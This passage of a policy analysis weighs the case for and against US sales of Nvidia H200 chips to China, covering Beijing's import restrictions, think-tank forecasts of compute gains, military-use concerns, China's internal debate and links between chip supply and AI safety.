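The Trump administration has also defended the policy as "strategic obsolescence", according to *Acceleration or Autonomy?* from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University. The United States would sell China powerful but outdated chips and keep the best for itself. This defence requires the H200 to be much less useful than newer chips, but doesn't require Chinese companies to become dependent on Nvidia. The administration is divided over how well it has protected those newer chips. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce Secretary Howard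 Lutnick of failing to keep Nvidia's most advanced products out of China, according to PBS News' *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips* (2026).

### Beijing's refusal and the case for selling

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, acknowledged early on that Beijing might not cooperate. He said China was "rejecting" the H200 and had outfoxed the American strategy, according to a note in Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026). In an August stock exchange filing quoted by AsiaOne, Nvidia confirmed that the Chinese government had "restricted" the licensed sales.

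Supporters can reply that Chinese demand was strong. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, and exporters requested licences for 3.4 million chips. This demand shows that the policy might have worked if companies had been free to choose. But developers get used to Nvidia's hardware only by working with it, so the orders did not have that effect while the chips stayed outside the mainland.

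Supporters also blame earlier export controls for Beijing's refusal. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues that Washington pushed Chinese companies towards local suppliers and so built up the rival it feared. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, he points to the $47 billion chip investment fund that China launched in May 2024. Washington's reversals over the H20 in 2025 gave Beijing reasons for distrust.

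However, the 2024 fund was the third of its kind. China launched the first in 2014, eight years before the United States restricted advanced AI chips, so the controls did not create the policy of self-sufficiency. They probably made Beijing more determined and gave domestic chipmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that China would develop its own chip industry "one way or another", and that selling it chips would only help it in the meantime. Beijing's behaviour since then fits the first claim well, but too few chips have been delivered to test the second.

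Even full approval of the July plan, which reserved inference for Chinese chips, would have left Huang with much of his worry. Chinese engineers would have kept using CUDA for training, as he hoped, but they would also have adapted the finished models to run well on Huawei's hardware. Foreign customers who download those models care mostly about how well they run.

Selling H200s would also do little to slow Huawei as long as it can sell every chip it makes. Before any sales began, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made this point in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The paper argues that exports would add to China's supply rather than replace domestic chips, and that Beijing would guarantee Huawei customers anyway by restricting foreign chips in important sectors.

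A better argument for sales is that keeping DeepSeek supplied with Nvidia chips could slow Huawei's progress, even if Huawei sold just as many of its own chips. Skilled developers such as DeepSeek find faults in Huawei's software and help fix them, while a state-owned company that buys Huawei chips to meet a quota may contribute much less. IFP replied that Beijing had already made DeepSeek work with Huawei, and that better software would be of little use without enough chips. The first reply is convincing, but the second depends on how long Huawei's manufacturing problems last.

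### The case against selling

Opponents first argue that the United States has far more computing power than China, and that most of its other advantages in AI are smaller or less secure. In *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called computing power America's greatest advantage in AI. Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, opened his testimony to a House committee in January 2026 with a passage he then said he had copied word for word from the Trump administration. It described denying AI computing power to adversaries as a matter of national security.

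A lead in computing power can also grow over time. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025), more chips lead to better products, which bring in more revenue that companies can spend on research. OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research, including experiments with new training methods. A Chinese company with more H200s could therefore train a larger model now and also improve its later ones.

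Huang disputes that China has a meaningful shortage of computing power. He told Patel that China had plenty of electricity and empty data centres, and could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. He also said that better algorithms had contributed more to AI than better hardware, and that China had half of the world's AI researchers.

Patel answered that cheap electricity made imported chips more valuable to China. Each chip adds computing power straight away in a country that already has power and buildings waiting for it. He raised a similar objection about researchers, since a large skilled workforce can do more with more computing power. Chinese companies' willingness to pay two to four times the licensed price for an H200 supports his argument, because they would have little reason to do so if domestic chips were as plentiful as Huang said.

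Huang also reassured Patel that the United States had 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else. Epoch AI's estimates imply a much smaller lead over China, roughly seven to one. If all 600,000 H200s entered China, the United States would still have between five and six times as much computing power.

The H200's age limits Chinese companies less than the administration's "strategic obsolescence" defence suggests. IFP estimated that a Chinese company would pay about 50 per cent more to build an H200 training cluster as powerful as an American cluster of newer Blackwell chips. Running finished models on H200s would cost anywhere from the same amount to five times as much, depending on the model and how quickly users needed answers. These estimates assume that developers train with 8-bit numbers. If American companies learned to train with 4-bit numbers, which the H200 cannot process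 directly, the cost gap would be much wider.

#### Military use

Many opponents also fear that chips sold to private companies will help China's armed forces. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites a study of companies that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military. It reports that nearly three quarters of them were civilian companies that disclosed no state ownership. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), mentions dozens of military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models, for purposes including surveillance and battlefield decisions.

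Withholding H200s would not stop the military from using models that companies have already released. But these cases undermine the promise that exporters can separate civilian from military use. A company could deny the military all access to its H200s and still use them to train a model that the army later downloads. The licence conditions restrict access to the chips and the transfer of some model weights, but can do little about a model its developer has made public.

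### Forecasts and deliveries

IFP compared the computing power the United States and China would each gain from chips produced in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, it expected the United States to gain 21 to 49 times as much as China. Unlimited H200 exports would reduce this to between 1.3 and 6.7 times. The result depends on how many chips China would buy and whether American companies could make full use of 4-bit numbers. IFP also assumed that the Chinese government would contribute up to $15 billion in subsidies.

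The two sets of figures are not quite comparable, because IFP included some smuggled Blackwell chips in the export scenarios but none in the baseline. Some of the fall in the American lead therefore comes from the smuggled chips rather than from H200 sales.

CNAS instead calculated how many chips the January rule would allow. It started from an estimate that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, assumed that 85 per cent had gone to American customers, and halved the result to reflect the rule's 50 per cent cap. That gave 850,000 H200s, and adding AMD's chips brought the total to the equivalent of about 890,000. CNAS expected Chinese chipmakers to produce a combined equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, a figure it reached by averaging two very different outside estimates.

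Two other institutes reached similar results. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that one million H200s would increase the computing power China installed in 2026 by 250 per cent. IAPS put the increase at more than 250 per cent for about 890,000 chips. It also calculated that 100,000 H200s could let DeepSeek serve more than 800 million users a month.

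These percentages look large because they compare H200s with one year of Chinese production. According to Epoch AI, China already had about two million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips, by the end of 2025. Adding 890,000 H200s would have increased that total by about 45 per cent.

CNAS's figure for Chinese production also now looks too low. Epoch expects Huawei alone to produce the equivalent of about 880,000 H200s in 2026, more than twice what CNAS expected from the whole country. The table shows how much Epoch's higher figure changes the effect of importing different numbers of chips.

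| H200s reaching China | What the number represents | Share of CNAS's forecast for Chinese production | Share of Epoch's estimate for Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Reported deliveries, if five companies received 10,000 each | 13% | 6% |
| 89,000 | Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October, at $27,000 each | 23% | 10% |
| 200,000 | The most Beijing's July plan was likely to allow | 51% | 23% |
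| 600,000 | The stock | 154% | 68% |
| 890,000 | CNAS's estimate of the US limit | 228% | 101% |

BIS approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, almost exactly the maximum that CNAS had estimated in January. Actual deliveries were probably about a tenth of that or less, so the harm so far is much smaller than the forecasts might suggest if read as predictions of deliveries.

Opponents can reply that Beijing could release the rest with a single decision. CNAS noted in January that informal restrictions let the Chinese government adjust imports quickly, and compared them with the customs inspections it used to limit fertiliser exports in 2021. But if Nvidia still owns most of the chips in Hong Kong, the company would also have to resume deliveries.

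The effect of such a decision would be considerable, but much smaller than the worst forecasts. Epoch expects Nvidia to ship computing power equal to about 23 million H200s in 2026, or 26 times Huawei's output. If China also received all 600,000 H200s, the ratio would fall to about 15. The ratio is only a rough measure of the American lead, because Nvidia sells to many countries and American companies also use other chips.

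Delay also reduces the possible harm from the sales. CNAS put the historical growth of American computing power at about threefold a year. At that rate, the computing power of a fixed number of H200s would fall by two-thirds relative to the American total after a year in storage. Beijing's decision to hold the chips back has therefore given opponents of the sales some of what they wanted.

Producing the H200s may have delayed other Nvidia chips, even if China never uses the H200s. A later IFP analysis, from 2026, estimated that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 Blackwell B200s, because both use the same scarce memory. At that rate, making 600,000 H200s could delay about 450,000 B200s. The estimate assumes that memory suppliers cannot increase production at all. It also does not apply to chips that Nvidia had already made, and most of the Hong Kong stock could have come from Nvidia's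 inventory at the end of 2025.

The Carnegie Endowment distinguished between selling China a few hundred thousand H200-class chips and selling it several million. By that standard, the chips held in Hong Kong would not transform China's position on their own, and the larger question is whether more would follow. CFR was especially worried that the US government would apply the same formula to Blackwell chips. It estimated that selling China half as many GB300s as American customers had bought could mean 2.5 million chips, and would increase the computing power China installed in 2027 by more than 1,000 per cent. The ban on Blackwell-class sales proposed for the defence bill would prevent this while in force.

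### The debate in China

Chinese companies and officials disagree mainly about timing. The companies want the best chips now, because their competitors release new models every few months. Officials want domestic chipmakers to have enough customers to improve, even if that slows AI development for a while.

According to MERICS, the companies have signalled their need for Nvidia chips while remaining mindful of the political sensitivity. Their orders are better evidence of what they want than their public statements. Wei Shaojun, the semiconductor association's vice chairman, could speak more openly, and said that imports could ease shortages. His view is compatible with the goal of self-sufficiency while domestic chipmakers are selling all they make.

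Officials have to consider later years, when domestic output grows and companies with plenty of Nvidia hardware have less reason to switch to Chinese chips. By then, Chinese chipmakers would also have missed the chance to learn from the most demanding customers. CNAS and MERICS observed that uncertainty about H200 supplies helps Chinese chipmakers. A company that cannot count on receiving Nvidia's chips has to prepare to use domestic ones, even if officials eventually approve its order.

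Beijing's priorities for AI may also make the delay easier to accept. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026) that Chinese policymakers are aiming to put AI to practical use rather than to reach artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Factories, hospitals and government offices mostly need computing power to run trained models, and domestic chips can do much of that work. A shortage of training chips would then be a serious problem for a few AI developers but a smaller one for the national plan.

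The July terms gave each side something it wanted by separating training from inference. Wendy Chang, an analyst at MERICS, called the earlier approvals a "reality check" for China's chip ambitions because the leading AI companies still needed Nvidia. Beijing's refusal to approve large imports later in the year suggests that officials accepted this need but were willing to leave the companies without enough chips.

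### Chip supply and AI safety

Some of the disagreement is about the risks of AI itself. Patel asked Huang about Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced days earlier but not released to the public. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Patel argued that an American company reached this ability first because American companies had more computing power, and that it could therefore give others time to repair their systems. If a Chinese developer had got there first, attackers might have had the same ability before anyone was prepared. More chips would also let an attacker run many more copies of such a model at once.

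Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a fairly ordinary amount of computing power, and that China already had that much. If he is right, withholding H200s cannot prevent a Chinese company from building a similar model, though it could delay the company or limit how many copies of the model it could run. Huang rejected Patel's comparison of computing power with enriched uranium. He said that AI also helps defenders find and repair flaws, and that much of this work relies on open models, many of them Chinese.

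Chan's account of Beijing's aims is another objection to treating chip sales as part of a race. If Chinese policymakers are not trying to build AGI first, American companies have less reason to hurry. But the risk of misuse remains, because a model built for ordinary programming can also find security flaws, whatever its developer or government intended.

Huang instead wanted American and Chinese researchers to talk and agree on what not to use AI for. He thought treating China as an enemy made this harder. Such talks would not require chip sales or an end to export controls. Sales might improve relations, but the H200 licences have led to new disputes in Washington.

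Chips could also give Washington leverage in negotiations over AI. The investor Louis-Vincent Gave said Nvidia was trying to "hook" China and so gain power over it, according to AsiaOne. In principle, the United States could use that power to seek limits on dangerous uses of AI, either by threatening to cut off supplies or by offering more. But while Beijing restricts H200 imports and few of the chips enter China, both the threat and the offer are weak. Blackwell chips might be a stronger inducement, since Chinese buyers pay far more for them, but selling them would also add much more to China's computing power.
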